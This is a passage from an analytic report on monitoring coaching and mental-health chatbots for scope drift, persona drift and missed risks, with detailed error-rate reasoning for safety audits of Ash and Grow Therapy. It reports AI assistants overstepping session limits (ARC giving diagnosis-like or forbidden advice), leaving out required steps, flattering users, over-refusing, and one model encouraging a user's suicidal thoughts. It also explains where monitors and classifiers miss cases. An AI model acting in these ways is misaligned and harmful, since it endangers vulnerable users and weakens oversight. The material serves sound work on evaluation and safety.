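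An exam question put to a banking assistant is far out of scope. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, compared such distant cases with near ones, where the texts inside and outside the scope have a similar style and related subjects. Their monitors learn the scope only from examples inside it.

One monitor takes the internal numbers that the language model Gemma 2 produces as it processes a text and breaks them into recognisable features, such as "business acquisitions". It records which features in one layer tend to follow which features in the previous layer, and gives a high score to a text that produces unusual sequences. The comparison method further trains a copy of Gemma 2 on in-scope texts, then checks whether a new text is more probable under the copy than under the original.

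With thresholds that catch 95% of the texts outside the scope, the monitors wrongly flagged these shares of the texts inside it, using the smaller Gemma 2:

| Test | Feature sequences | Comparison of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Distant: discussion-group posts against film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| Distant: discussion-group posts against sentence pairs from a logic test | 20% | 0.3% |
| Near: requests about music, books and films against weather and restaurants | 15% | 15% |
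| Near: one news section against the other three | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| Near: 150 types of request to an assistant against other requests | 83% | 56% |

The difference between distant and near tests is clearest with the second method. Across both sizes of Gemma 2, it flagged at most 1.7% of acceptable texts in every distant test and at least 8.7% in every near one. The feature method is less consistent, doing badly on film reviews but well on one of the news sections. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute its failure on the 150 types of request to features too coarse to tell such specific requests apart. None of these texts came from coaching, and neither method takes a system prompt as input, so the rates themselves will not carry over to a coaching chatbot.

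Some of the errors come from debatable labels. When the scope was business news, the science and technology articles that the feature monitor most confidently accepted were mostly about technology companies' earnings and sales, which a reader could reasonably file under business too.

The walking coach has many cases like this. A user may ask what to eat before a long walk, whether cycling counts on a rest day, or how to sleep after an evening outing. The description "walking and the daily routine around it" does not settle whether any of these questions is on topic. More detail in the system prompt can help. In OffTopicEval, Qwen-3 30B refused 30% of open off-topic questions when given only the first paragraph of each system prompt, and 82% when given all eight. Llama 3.3 improved up to the sixth paragraph and then got somewhat worse.

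An operator could collect fifty borderline messages, decide whether each is on topic, put the clearest decisions into the system prompt and keep the rest as a test set. When the monitor is unsure, the coach could answer in one sentence and return to walking, which would do little harm whether or not the question was in scope. Questions about medication need a firmer rule. "Should I take my heart tablets before or after the walk?" is as close to the subject as the question about food, but a wrong answer could do serious harm.

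## ARC: measuring drift across whole coaching sessions

A coach can stay within its scope in every message and still fail to do what the session was for. The Singapore classifier cannot detect this because it checks one message at a time. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in ARC, a voice assistant that leads older adults through structured well-being sessions. The researchers labelled the transcripts for drift after the sessions, since no monitor checked for it live. Their labels show what a live monitor would need to detect.

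ARC ran on a speech version of GPT-4o from December 2024. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 used it on a tablet over three days, usually in two sessions a day of about six minutes each. Two of the six session types were check-ins, one on mood and anxiety and one on memory and thinking. The other four taught memory strategies, encouraged physical and social activity, or invited users to talk about their past. The prompt included a protocol for each session type that set the goal, the steps ARC had to deliver, the limits on what it could do and when to stop.

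A reply can therefore be right in one session and wrong in another. "You could try going to bed at ten" suits the session on physical wellness, which ends in a plan for a small change. The same reply breaks the protocol in the check-in on mood, because check-ins are only for assessment and must not offer advice.

### Functional, boundary and process drift

Viranda and colleagues counted a reply as drift if it departed from the session's goal or protocol. Even a single stray reply counted. The examples in this table are invented:

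| Kind of drift | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | An action that the protocol forbids in that session | In the check-in on mood, the user says she worries at night, and the assistant teaches her a breathing exercise. |
| Boundary | Going beyond the assistant's set limits | In the session on physical wellness, the assistant tells a user with a sore hip that he probably has arthritis. |
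| Process | Carrying out the session in the wrong way | The assistant asks about sleep, stairs and friends in one breath, or says goodbye before making a plan. |
| Content | Material that is off the goal or not in the protocol | In the session on memory strategies, the assistant recommends films. |

The paper names boundary drift but doesn't define it, so the meaning given here is inferred from ARC's prompts, which limit ARC to the role of an AI tool and not a clinician. There was also a label for "misgrounded" replies, presumably ones that rest on something the user never said.

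Content drift is a change of topic, while functional and process drift are faults of procedure that can occur even when the conversation stays on topic. A language model can also drift in persona, the character in which it speaks. Drift in topic, procedure and persona each needs a different monitor.

### Who labelled the replies

Three of the researchers independently coded the same 60 sessions, which contained 578 replies, and used their disagreements to refine the definitions. The first author then decided the final labels. The team used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to label the remaining sessions, giving it the coding manual, the session's protocol and four labelled sessions of the same type as examples. That left 36 hand-labelled sessions for testing the model.

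On those 36 sessions, the model's labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.70. But this figure covers all the labels, including those for ordinary replies, and agreement on drift alone was much weaker. The intraclass correlation for the share of drifting replies in each session was 0.22, where 1 means two labellers give every session the same share and a value near 0 means their figures are unrelated.

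The team also audited 12 new sessions. A co-author labelled them without seeing the model's labels, then reviewed difficult cases with the first author. They marked 30 replies as drift. The model marked 15 of these and no others, so its precision was 100% and its recall 50%. With only 30 replies, the true recall could be from about 33% to 67%.

Doubling the model's counts would not be a reliable correction, because the model's errors went in opposite directions in the two tests. In the audit, the model's share of drifting replies was on average 9 percentage points lower than the human share, while in the 36 test sessions it was 2 points higher. Viranda and colleagues call their drift results exploratory. The counts are more useful for comparing types and stages of session than for estimating how often drift occurs, but these comparisons assume that the model misses drift about equally often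 in all of them.

### Where and when ARC drifted

GPT-5.4-mini labelled 455 of 4,338 replies (10.5%) as drift. These replies formed 214 episodes, or unbroken runs of drifting replies, in 160 of the 449 sessions analysed. Episodes averaged about two replies. Functional drift occurred in 116 episodes, boundary drift in 80 and process drift in 26, and some episodes contained more than one kind.

The table compares drift with the share of required material that ARC delivered. Structural steps are parts of the session, such as the opening and the plan. Evidence-based components are techniques from the method behind the session, such as drawing out the user's own reasons for change.

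| Session | Replies labelled drift | Structural steps delivered | Evidence-based components delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood check-in | 7.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Memory check-in | 11.5% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Memory strategies | 11.4% | 67.7% | 79.8% |
| Physical wellness | 24.4% | 69.1% | 53.9% |
| Social wellness | 5.2% | 72.1% | 58.8% |
| Talking about the past | 2.0% | 88.5% | 84.9% |

The sessions on physical wellness, the closest to an exercise coach's work, account for 40% of all drifting replies. Boundary drift occurred in 49 of their 65 episodes. No drift was detected in 33 of the 76 sessions, while a minority drifted heavily. The researchers' statistical model therefore estimates a drift rate of 12.7% for a typical session, about half the overall share.

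To see when drift occurred, the team divided each session into ten equal parts. In physical wellness sessions, the share of drifting replies rose from 3% in the first part to a peak of 38% in the seventh (95% confidence interval 25% to 50%). Drift also peaked late, at 20% to 30%, in both check-ins and in the sessions on memory strategies.

This looks like a model following its instructions less closely as the session goes on, but the order of the session may explain it equally well. The physical sessions begin with the goal, then cover the user's habits, and end with a plan. An assistant helping someone plan has more opportunities to overstep its role than one asking how the week went. Testers could separate the two explanations by starting some sessions at the planning stage. If length is the cause, drift should start low in those sessions too.

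### The steps that ARC left out

Viranda and colleagues conclude that ARC's main weakness was incomplete delivery, not drift. In physical wellness, it omitted nearly half of the required evidence-based components. Users did not seem to mind, and their average ratings of ARC's usefulness were between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5. However, someone who has never seen the protocol cannot easily notice a missing step.

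Drift and omissions are hard to compare in size because drift is measured as a share of replies and omissions as a share of components. If the labeller missed half the drift, nearly half of the replies in physical wellness drifted. The table shows that the two problems can occur separately. Social wellness had little drift and many omissions, while the memory check-in had more drift and few omissions. Fixing the drift might therefore not restore the missing steps.

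A monitor that only checks for wrong content cannot detect this kind of omission, because no reply contains the fault. Suppose the walking coach must ask why the user wants to walk, agree on three days and discuss what might get in the way. It does the first two, then wishes the user a good week and ends the session. Each reply would pass a check for harm, topic and forbidden advice.

To find the omission, the software needs a list of the required steps and a record of which ones the coach has completed. Viranda and colleagues suggest tracking progress this way but did not test it. A good time to check is when the coach tries to say goodbye. If a step is still open, the software can hold back the goodbye and tell the model what is missing. Bloom's developers enforced one step, the weekly plan, in much the same way.

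A checklist also raises false alarms. If the user has explained over two earlier messages why she wants to walk, a monitor that looks for an explicit question would still count the step as missing. She may also have to leave to catch a bus before the list is complete. Keeping her talking would put the protocol ahead of her needs, so the software should let her go and save the open step for next time.

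### Eight replies that slide off the subject

Slow topic drift is hard to detect because each reply answers the user's last message and closely resembles the reply before it, so a monitor that checks only the latest exchange misses the drift. Checking replies against the system prompt may not help either if the prompt allows a broader range of subjects than the session's goal does.

Here is an invented session whose goal is to plan three walks for next week. The similarities are cosines, as in the Singapore tests.

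| Reply | What the coach writes about | Similarity to previous reply | Similarity to goal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which days suit three walks | – | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | Walking after work despite feeling tired | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | Sleeping more to have energy for walks | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | A bedtime routine | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Caffeine and sleep | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
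| 6 | Caffeine in tea and coffee | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 7 | Good decaffeinated coffee | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| 8 | Coffee machines | 0.98 | 0.17 | 1.58 |

The numbers come from a simplified example in which each reply turns 10 degrees further from the goal. Neighbouring replies then always have a similarity of cos 10°, or 0.98, while reply t has a similarity of cos(10t°) to the goal. Real conversations move less regularly, but many small steps in one direction still add up to a large shift.

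The running total adds up how far the replies are from the goal, after subtracting an allowance for normal variation:

total(t) = max(0, total(t − 1) + distance(t) − 0.2)

Here distance(t) is 1 minus the similarity to the goal. The total starts at 0 and falls when the coach returns to the subject. Adding up the changes from one reply to the next would not work, because replies differ a little even in a conversation only about walking, and that total would never fall.

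Suppose a monitor flags a reply if its similarity to the previous reply is below 0.7, its similarity to the goal is below 0.6, or the running total is above 0.5. The comparison with the previous reply flags nothing. The comparison with the fixed goal, often called an anchor, flags reply 6. The running total flags reply 7, and by then the coach is recommending coffee.

### When a change of subject is right

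The running total is slower because it tolerates brief detours. Suppose that after reply 2 the user mentions a tight chest. The coach asks about it and tells him to see a doctor before walking again, then returns to the plan once he has agreed. The reply about his chest might have a similarity to the goal of 0.45. In another session, the user has sprained an ankle, and she and the coach agree to plan seated exercises instead. From then on every reply has a similarity of 0.45. The coach behaves well in both sessions, so every flag in the last two columns is a false alarm:

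| Measure | Slow slide to coffee | One reply about the chest | Lasting change to seated exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous reply | Never flags | Flags the change and the return | Flags the change |
| Fixed anchor | Flags from reply 6 | Flags once | Flags every reply after the change |
| Running total | Flags from reply 7 | Does not flag | Flags from the second reply after the change |

The running total can easily lose its advantage. A reply with a similarity of 0.45 adds 0.35, so a second reply about the chest would bring the total to 0.70 and trigger a flag, even though two replies are not excessive for a symptom like that.

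The monitor needs a new anchor for the seated exercises. The software could replace the old goal when the user asks for a change and the operator's scope permits it. It should not do so after every change of subject, because the monitor would then in effect compare each reply with the previous one and again miss the gradual drift to coffee.

All three measures also have a more basic weakness: they detect only changes of topic. In ARC, just 13 of the 214 episodes contained content drift. A breathing exercise in a check-in about anxiety is on topic, so its similarity to the session's goal would be high. A monitor has to check the exercise against the protocol to recognise the fault.

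### A monitor with a memory of the session

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests a monitor that carries information from one turn to the next. It was designed to detect deliberate misuse, such as a user who collects the parts of a forbidden procedure through a series of harmless questions. One of its signals is the distance from a fixed anchor:

distance(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

e₀ is the list of numbers for the user's stated purpose at the start, and eₜ is the list for a summary of the conversation at turn t. The monitor also tracks how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed and whether it is refusing less often. A small network called CRA-Net reads these signals in order, along with others such as the length of each reply, and updates a risk score at every turn.

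The main test used 240 invented sessions with eight user turns each. Half contained one of three kinds of misuse, and the others were harmless sessions on similar topics. For each monitor the researchers chose a threshold on separate sessions to catch 90% of the misuse:

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the anchor | 0.553 | 66.7% |
| Fixed weighted sum of the three signals | 0.598 | 66.7% |
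| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 0% |

Distance from the anchor had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for two kinds of misuse but 0.00 for the third, in which the user gathers facts about one person, so its poor average is misleading. For the third kind, every harmless session scored higher than every harmful one, perhaps because a user building a profile of someone has no need to change the subject.

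CRA-Net's score measures how well it detects the kinds of misuse it was trained on. A variant trained on four kinds had an average AUROC of only 0.647 on a kind left out of its training, and one trained on two kinds had 0.259, which is worse than guessing. The network did better on attacks written by people, with an AUROC of 0.919, although it was trained only on invented ones. The users in these sessions aren't seeking coaching, and none of the sessions resemble one in which a coach drifts from walking to coffee. An operator would therefore have to train such a network on coaching transcripts with labelled drift, which are scarce.

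*Stateful Guardrails* rejects the best monitor in the table for live use because of its price, the one to three seconds of delay and the need to send transcripts to another company. The price is hardly a problem for a small service. At the quoted $0.0003 per eight-turn session, checking the walking coach's 20,000 monthly replies once, as 1,000 sessions of 20, would cost about a dollar. Sending health conversations to a third party is a more serious objection than the price.

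Its perfect score is also a poor guide to how well a model would detect drift in coaching. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model given a detailed manual and worked examples, found only half of the drifting replies in ARC's audit. It is probably much easier to judge whether a whole session is an attack than whether one kindly worded suggestion broke the protocol of a check-in.

### Whether drift keeps growing

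In the coffee example, drift grows with every reply. It need not do so in practice. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far several small open models moved away from a reference model, GPT-4.1, over a conversation. The researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

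The sum runs over the possible tokens y, to which the tested model gives probability q(y) and the reference model gives p(y). D is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the tested model gives higher probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

In one task the model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while the user kept asking for something more conversational. In another it played a customer of a shop or an airline with a fixed goal. D fluctuated around a steady level over the turns and did not climb without limit. For each model, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

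change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low ones to rise, and D settles at −a/b, where the expected change is zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this level was 20.4. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6. A language model grading the replies on a five-point scale also scored them 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with reminders, but in some runs drift resumed after the reminder.

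A negative b is weak evidence that a force pulls the model back, because random variation alone would make b negative. A lower value is likely to follow an unusually high one whatever the cause. The rewriting task also lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out slow growth over a longer session.

A coach whose drift has levelled off can also still behave unacceptably. If it settles into giving unrequested advice in every third reply, it has stopped drifting by this measure but still breaks the rule in every session. D also depends on the reference model, so a coach could differ from GPT-4.1 in harmless ways or share its faults. The finding about reminders is more useful to an operator, since software can easily repeat the session's goal and open steps every few turns. Reminders still call for caution, because in OffTopicEval's tests a reminder of the system prompt made some models refuse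 many acceptable questions.

### Drift of persona

A coaching chatbot can keep to its topic and protocol but start to talk like someone else, such as a devoted friend who agrees with everything. Measures of meaning are poorly suited to detecting this change. In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built a collection of conversations in which users ask for changes of tone, and found that the wording changed while the meaning stayed similar.

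*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's persona from its internal activations. The researchers had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester. The Assistant Axis is the direction they got by subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual persona.

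They then had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with coding and writing, but all three moved much further from it in therapy-like talk and philosophical discussions about AI. These results describe how far the average reply moved, not how often a shift occurred. The models also had no system prompt, whereas a coaching chatbot has one that describes its role.

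The distance matters because harmful replies were rare near the assistant end of the axis and more common away from it. The link is only moderate, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and depends on the role. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful replies. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 moved steadily away from its usual persona and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

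Unlike the slide to coffee, this movement does not seem to build up by itself. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved the models away, while practical questions kept them in place. A mood coach receives many such disclosures, so it may need a persona check from the first reply.

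Lu and colleagues also tested a correction called activation capping. At selected layers the software changes the model's internal numbers h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, h·v is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is below τ, the software raises it to τ. On prompts that use a role to extract harmful answers, this adjustment reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence.

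Like PGuard, the method requires access to the model's internal numbers. It also changes a reply without judging whether anything was wrong with it. A grieving user may need replies that depart somewhat from the standard assistant's, and a test with clinicians would be needed to find out whether capped replies still sound warm to that user.

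## Ash and Grow Therapy: counting misses and false alarms in live services

The ARC team's labelling model missed half of the drifting replies, which only a blind check by a person revealed. A live service produces far more conversations than its staff can read, so the operator has to choose which ones people check, and errors in the rest stay hidden. Two American companies, each studying its own product, have described how they choose. Slingshot AI audited 20,000 conversations with its mental-health chatbot, Ash, and Grow Therapy's clinicians reviewed a selection from about 350,000 conversations with its AI coach.

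Slingshot AI launched Ash in July 2025, according to Behavioral Health Business' *With $93M Raised, Slingshot Debuts AI-Powered Therapy Service* (2025). Users talk or write to it, and it remembers earlier conversations. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report the audit in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund a fifth author's research.

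### Ash's two layers

The first layer is the conversational model itself. Slingshot AI trained it on psychotherapy data and expert annotations, partly so it would detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it does, it refers the user to crisis services such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line.

The second layer is a separate classifier that reads only what the user writes. An embedding model first picks out every message that might be relevant, then a slower language model rechecks those messages to remove false alarms. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's output more closely for up to five turns. The conversation continues, so a user who mentions a suicide attempt from years ago may see the banner and still talk with Ash about it.

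The classifier and the conversational model can make different mistakes. One user had explained to Ash a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant "intensely thinking of it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier flagged nothing, but the conversational model decoded the message and gave crisis resources.

Like MindGuard, the classifier checks the user's messages. The audit also checked Ash's replies, but only for whether a user at risk had received crisis resources.

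### From 20,000 conversations to 344

The team drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times. An LLM judge's verdicts vary from run to run, as those of Bloom's classifiers did, so the number of runs that flagged a conversation can serve as a rough score. The team set aside the flagged conversations that the classifier had already caught, because those users had seen the banner. Two psychologists read the remaining flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements.

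| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

In September, a conversation went to the clinicians if at least one of four runs flagged it. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the team raised the threshold to three of four. The clinicians then confirmed a risk in 51% of the conversations they reviewed, up from 16%.

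The psychologists agreed on 97% of the conversations. About a quarter of these contained a confirmed risk, so chance agreement would be about 64% and kappa about 0.9. This is far higher agreement than among the psychologists who labelled MindGuard's test messages, perhaps because judging a whole conversation is easier than judging one message.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but did not name a hotline. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to cut herself without mentioning crisis resources. She had received those resources a week earlier, and she wrote after the conversation that the urge had gone. Some clinicians might have handled that conversation the same way, but the team counted it as a failure because it met the definition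 they had already set.

Stamatis and colleagues give the failure rate as 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 are all the conversations the judge flagged, including 264 in which the clinicians found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed risks that the classifier missed, the conversational model failed in 3, or 3.75%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 1% to 11%. The 3.75% rate better measures how well the model works as a backup for the classifier.

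The table also sets an upper limit on the classifier's recall among the judge-flagged conversations. If all 456 conversations the classifier caught contained a real risk, its recall was 456 out of 536, or 85%. Nobody checked those 456. If a quarter of them were false alarms, recall would be 81%, and if half were, 74%.

### Six cases in a random sample

Clinicians saw only what the judge had flagged, so this part of the audit could not reveal a risk that both the judge and the classifier had missed. The judge's instructions make such misses possible because they describe false alarms as "deeply harmful" and tell the judge not to flag most users who have passing thoughts of death but say they will not act on them. The instructions also say that the classifier had not flagged the session, although the judge read every conversation, including those the classifier had flagged. This could have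 made the judge less likely to flag a conversation.

To check for such misses, the team drew 600 conversations at random from the same 20,000. Clinicians read them without knowing the verdicts of the judge or the classifier, and confirmed a risk in six:

| | Flagged by at least 3 of 4 judge runs | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk confirmed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No risk | 5 | 589 | 594 |

The judge's recall was 100% and its precision 54.5%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six cases.

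Six cases show that the judge can detect risk conversations, but they are too few to measure its recall precisely. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that missed one risk conversation in four would still have an 18% chance of catching all six (0.75^6). Precision is also uncertain, with an interval from 23% to 83%. The false-alarm rate was 0.8%, with an interval from 0.3% to 1.9%. This estimate is much more precise because it is based on 594 conversations.

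Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in the 600 conversations and conclude, by the rule of three, that at most 0.5% of all conversations end in a failure. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only six of the 600 involved a person at risk, so a chatbot that never gave anyone crisis resources would have failed in only 1% of the sample. The share of people at risk who get no help is a more useful rate. With no failures in six cases, that share could still be as high as 39%.

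The team also estimates that the 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. The higher figure is the three known failures divided by 0.54, the lowest plausible recall of the judge. The estimate assumes that Ash handles the conversations the judge misses just as well as the ones it flags. Ash may well handle them worse, because it may also miss hints that are too faint for the judge.

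The random sample also casts doubt on the classifier's 456 catches that nobody checked. If 1% of all conversations contain a real risk, about 200 of the 20,000 should, or between 75 and 430 allowing for chance. Yet the classifier's catches and the clinicians' 80 confirmed cases add up to 536. Unless the clinicians were stricter when they read the random sample, many of the classifier's catches must have been false alarms. If there were 200 real cases and the classifier missed at least 80, its recall would be at most 60%. Stamatis and colleagues do not report how many of the six cases it caught.

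They also give no false-alarm rate for the classifier. The 0.8% is the rate for the judge, whose flags users never see. Clinicians could estimate how often the banner appears without good reason by reading just a random hundred of the 456.

### Choosing which conversations to read

The clinicians found a risk in about one in four of the conversations that the judge had flagged, which gave them enough cases to study how Ash fails. In the random sample they found a risk in one in a hundred, so collecting 80 cases that way would have meant reading about 8,000 conversations. The random sample is still useful because it shows how much the flagged sample leaves out.

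The same reasoning applies to replies. The walking coach's monitor passes 19,414 replies a month, of which 10 are bad. If a reviewer reads 600 of the passed replies at random, she will most likely find no bad ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of the passed replies, or 97, could then be bad. The monitor's recall is 95%, but she could conclude only that it is at least about 66%.

She can find more misses for the same effort by using the monitor's scores. Suppose 1,000 of the passed replies scored just below the threshold, and 8 of the 10 bad ones are among them. She reads 300 of these and 300 of the other 18,414. To estimate the total number of misses, she scales up what she finds in each group:

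misses ≈ N₁x₁/n₁ + N₂x₂/n₂

N is the number of replies in a group, n is the number she reads, and x is the number of bad ones she finds. If she finds two bad replies in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 1,000 × 2/300, or about 7, which is close to the true number. She has also seen two mistakes and can look for their cause.

The drawback is that she has read fewer of the low-scoring replies. She found no bad replies in 300, but that group could still contain up to 184, and finding just one would have added 61 to the estimate. Reading near the threshold is a good way to find faults, but only a large random sample can rule out a large number of misses elsewhere.

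The September audit included a check of this kind. In 318 conversations, only one or two of the four judge runs had raised a flag, too few for December's threshold. None of these conversations ended in a failure. Clinicians can't have read all 318, since only 276 September conversations reached them. The classifier must have caught the ones they didn't read, and the banner had already supplied the resources in those conversations.

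### What the Ash audit leaves out

The audit covers only suicide and self-harm, the subject on which Ash also did best in a separate test of harmful replies. In that test, researchers sent 30 prompts on three subjects, 100 times each, to Ash's conversational model without the classifier or the rest of the app. GPT-4o rated 0.4% of the replies harmful for self-harm and suicide, 8.4% for eating disorders and 9.9% for drug use. Most of the six general models in the comparison did worse, with harmful replies to 18–58% of the eating-disorder prompts. But a user like Sharon Maxwell, who tested Tessa, would be asking about eating disorders, where Ash's model gave harmful replies far more often than on suicide and self-harm, and the audit did not look for such failures.

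Ash can also be too careful. When asked which online resources are best for someone who has had suicidal thoughts, it answered directly only 25% of the time, while the general models did so 74–100% of the time. Evading a request for help is also a kind of false alarm, but the audit of real conversations did not count it.

### Grow Therapy's coach

Grow Therapy connects patients with therapists and offers patients an AI coach to use between appointments. The coach is not supposed to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Therapists can read their clients' conversations with it and turn it off. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes ten months of use and 352,649 conversations. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

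Every message from a client goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply. The other, the safety model, checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. The software sends the reply unless the safety model finds a serious concern. In that case, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and alerts the therapist, who decides whether the client may use the coach again. For lesser concerns, such as a gambling problem, the coach asks follow-up questions and offers resources.

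A third language model scores each reply as the conversation goes on and updates the score of the whole conversation, as Smalley explains in *Building coach*, an engineering article by the company. The scores cover matters such as empathy, safety and whether the coach merely agrees with the client. They do not hold a reply back, so if the coach gives bad advice in answer to an ordinary message, the client will read it, and a clinician may see it later.

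Scult and colleagues say that reading every conversation would not be a good alternative, even if the company could afford it. They cite research in which even motivated people struggled to stay alert to rare events for more than half an hour. Grow Therapy's clinicians therefore read conversations in which the safety model intervened, a larger share of those that were unusually long or had low scores, and a random sample of unflagged ones. Lapses in attention also affect reviews of random samples like Slingshot AI's, in which 99 of every 100 conversations contained no risk. An operator could measure these lapses by slipping a few conversations known to contain risk into each batch and counting how many the reviewers notice.

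### Needless interruptions and one-sided replies

The clinicians' review found two faults. The first was that the safety model repeatedly raised false alarms, sending clients with panic symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. The confusion is understandable because a panic attack, like a heart attack, can cause a tight chest, a racing heart and a fear of dying. Such a mistake is worse for the client here than it would be with Ash or Woebot, because the conversation stops and she loses the coach until someone restores it.

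Smalley writes that the company would rather occasionally frustrate a client this way than miss a real emergency. Grow Therapy still adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced the needless interruptions "without compromising detection of genuine clinical concern", but they give no figures for the interruptions or the detection.

A team can test such a claim without reading many messages. Smalley describes a "shadow mode", in which a new prompt runs on live traffic without affecting clients. Suppose the old safety prompt flags 200 messages in a week, and the new one flags 120 of those and no others. Clinicians need to read only the 80 that the old prompt alone flagged. If 78 were harmless and 2 were emergencies, the new prompt prevents 78 false alarms but misses two emergencies that the old one caught. The other messages don't affect the comparison because both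 prompts classified them the same way, though some may be emergencies that both missed.

If the old prompt's 200 flags included 40 real emergencies and the new prompt also flagged all 40, the new prompt could still miss up to about 7% of such cases in the long run. That risk matters even more for an exercise coach, whose users may have a tight chest for reasons other than panic.

The second fault was in the coach's replies, which tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people and did not help the client consider their own part. Scult and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation about a friend who blames her rudeness on bipolar disorder. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests distance and finally tells the client, "Protecting yourself is the right call here." Each reply sounds supportive, and a harm filter would probably pass them all. The fault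 is easier to notice in the whole conversation, where the coach never asks how the friend might see it.

The team traced the problem partly to the coach's memory. The more of the conversation the model received, the more it adopted the client's view. The company shortened the memory, and according to Scult and colleagues, the coach's scores for not simply agreeing improved measurably, though they again give no numbers. A shorter memory also has risks. If a client mentions an eating disorder early on and asks about dieting much later, the coach may give dangerous advice because it no longer has the earlier message.

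### The error rates Grow Therapy does not give

Scult and colleagues report one result about the automated scores. Clinicians confirmed poor quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. They add that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that depends on how many conversations are flagged, which they don't report. If p is the share flagged, and problems are four times as common among those, then

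recall = 4p / (1 + 3p)

Flagging 5% of conversations would catch 17% of the poor ones, and flagging 10% would catch 31%. To catch half, the model would have to flag 20%, or about 70,000 of the 352,649. Flagged conversations are poor about four times as often as the rest. That ratio is low compared with the walking coach's monitor, whose flagged replies are bad about 630 times as often as the rest. But poor quality is harder to define than harm, and reviewers may disagree about it more.

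Scult and colleagues report no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the safety model. They also don't report how many conversations it paused, how many the clinicians read, how large the random sample was or how often reviewers agreed. If the company published the random sample's size and results, readers could estimate how many cases the model misses.

Smalley claims in her article that the system "correctly identifies 99% of potential safety concerns". She does not explain who decided what counted as a concern or how many there were. If 99% is recall on invented test conversations, it may not hold for real ones. If it is accuracy and concerns are rare, a safety model that never flagged anything might score as well.

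Other services publish even less. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* is a study of a mental-health voice and text chatbot by researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Two team members read transcripts twice a week to look for missed risks and poor replies, but the study did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates.

### Three ways to grade a coaching conversation

Reviewers need written criteria. *Think FAST* (Neary, Fulton and colleagues, 2025) describes a set developed for Coach Iris, the team's own chatbot for people in weight-loss treatment. Trained reviewers rate each conversation as acceptable or unacceptable on fidelity to a coaching method, accuracy, safety and tone, then give an overall verdict. They can also rate single replies and tag them to explain the fault.

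The tags cover all three kinds of fault the walking coach's operator wants to find. "Harm" includes failing to notice a risk, "openq" marks replies that jump to advice without asking anything, and "scope" marks attempts to answer something the coach should not. Neary and colleagues count "try eating less calories" as harmful even from a coach for people who want to lose weight. Tessa gave similar advice to people at risk of an eating disorder.

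An earlier version had a middle rating, "concerning", which the team removed because it let reviewers avoid a decision. A reply without a rating counts as acceptable, so the records don't distinguish a reply that a reviewer judged good from one that nobody looked at closely. Neary and colleagues have not yet measured how well reviewers agree.

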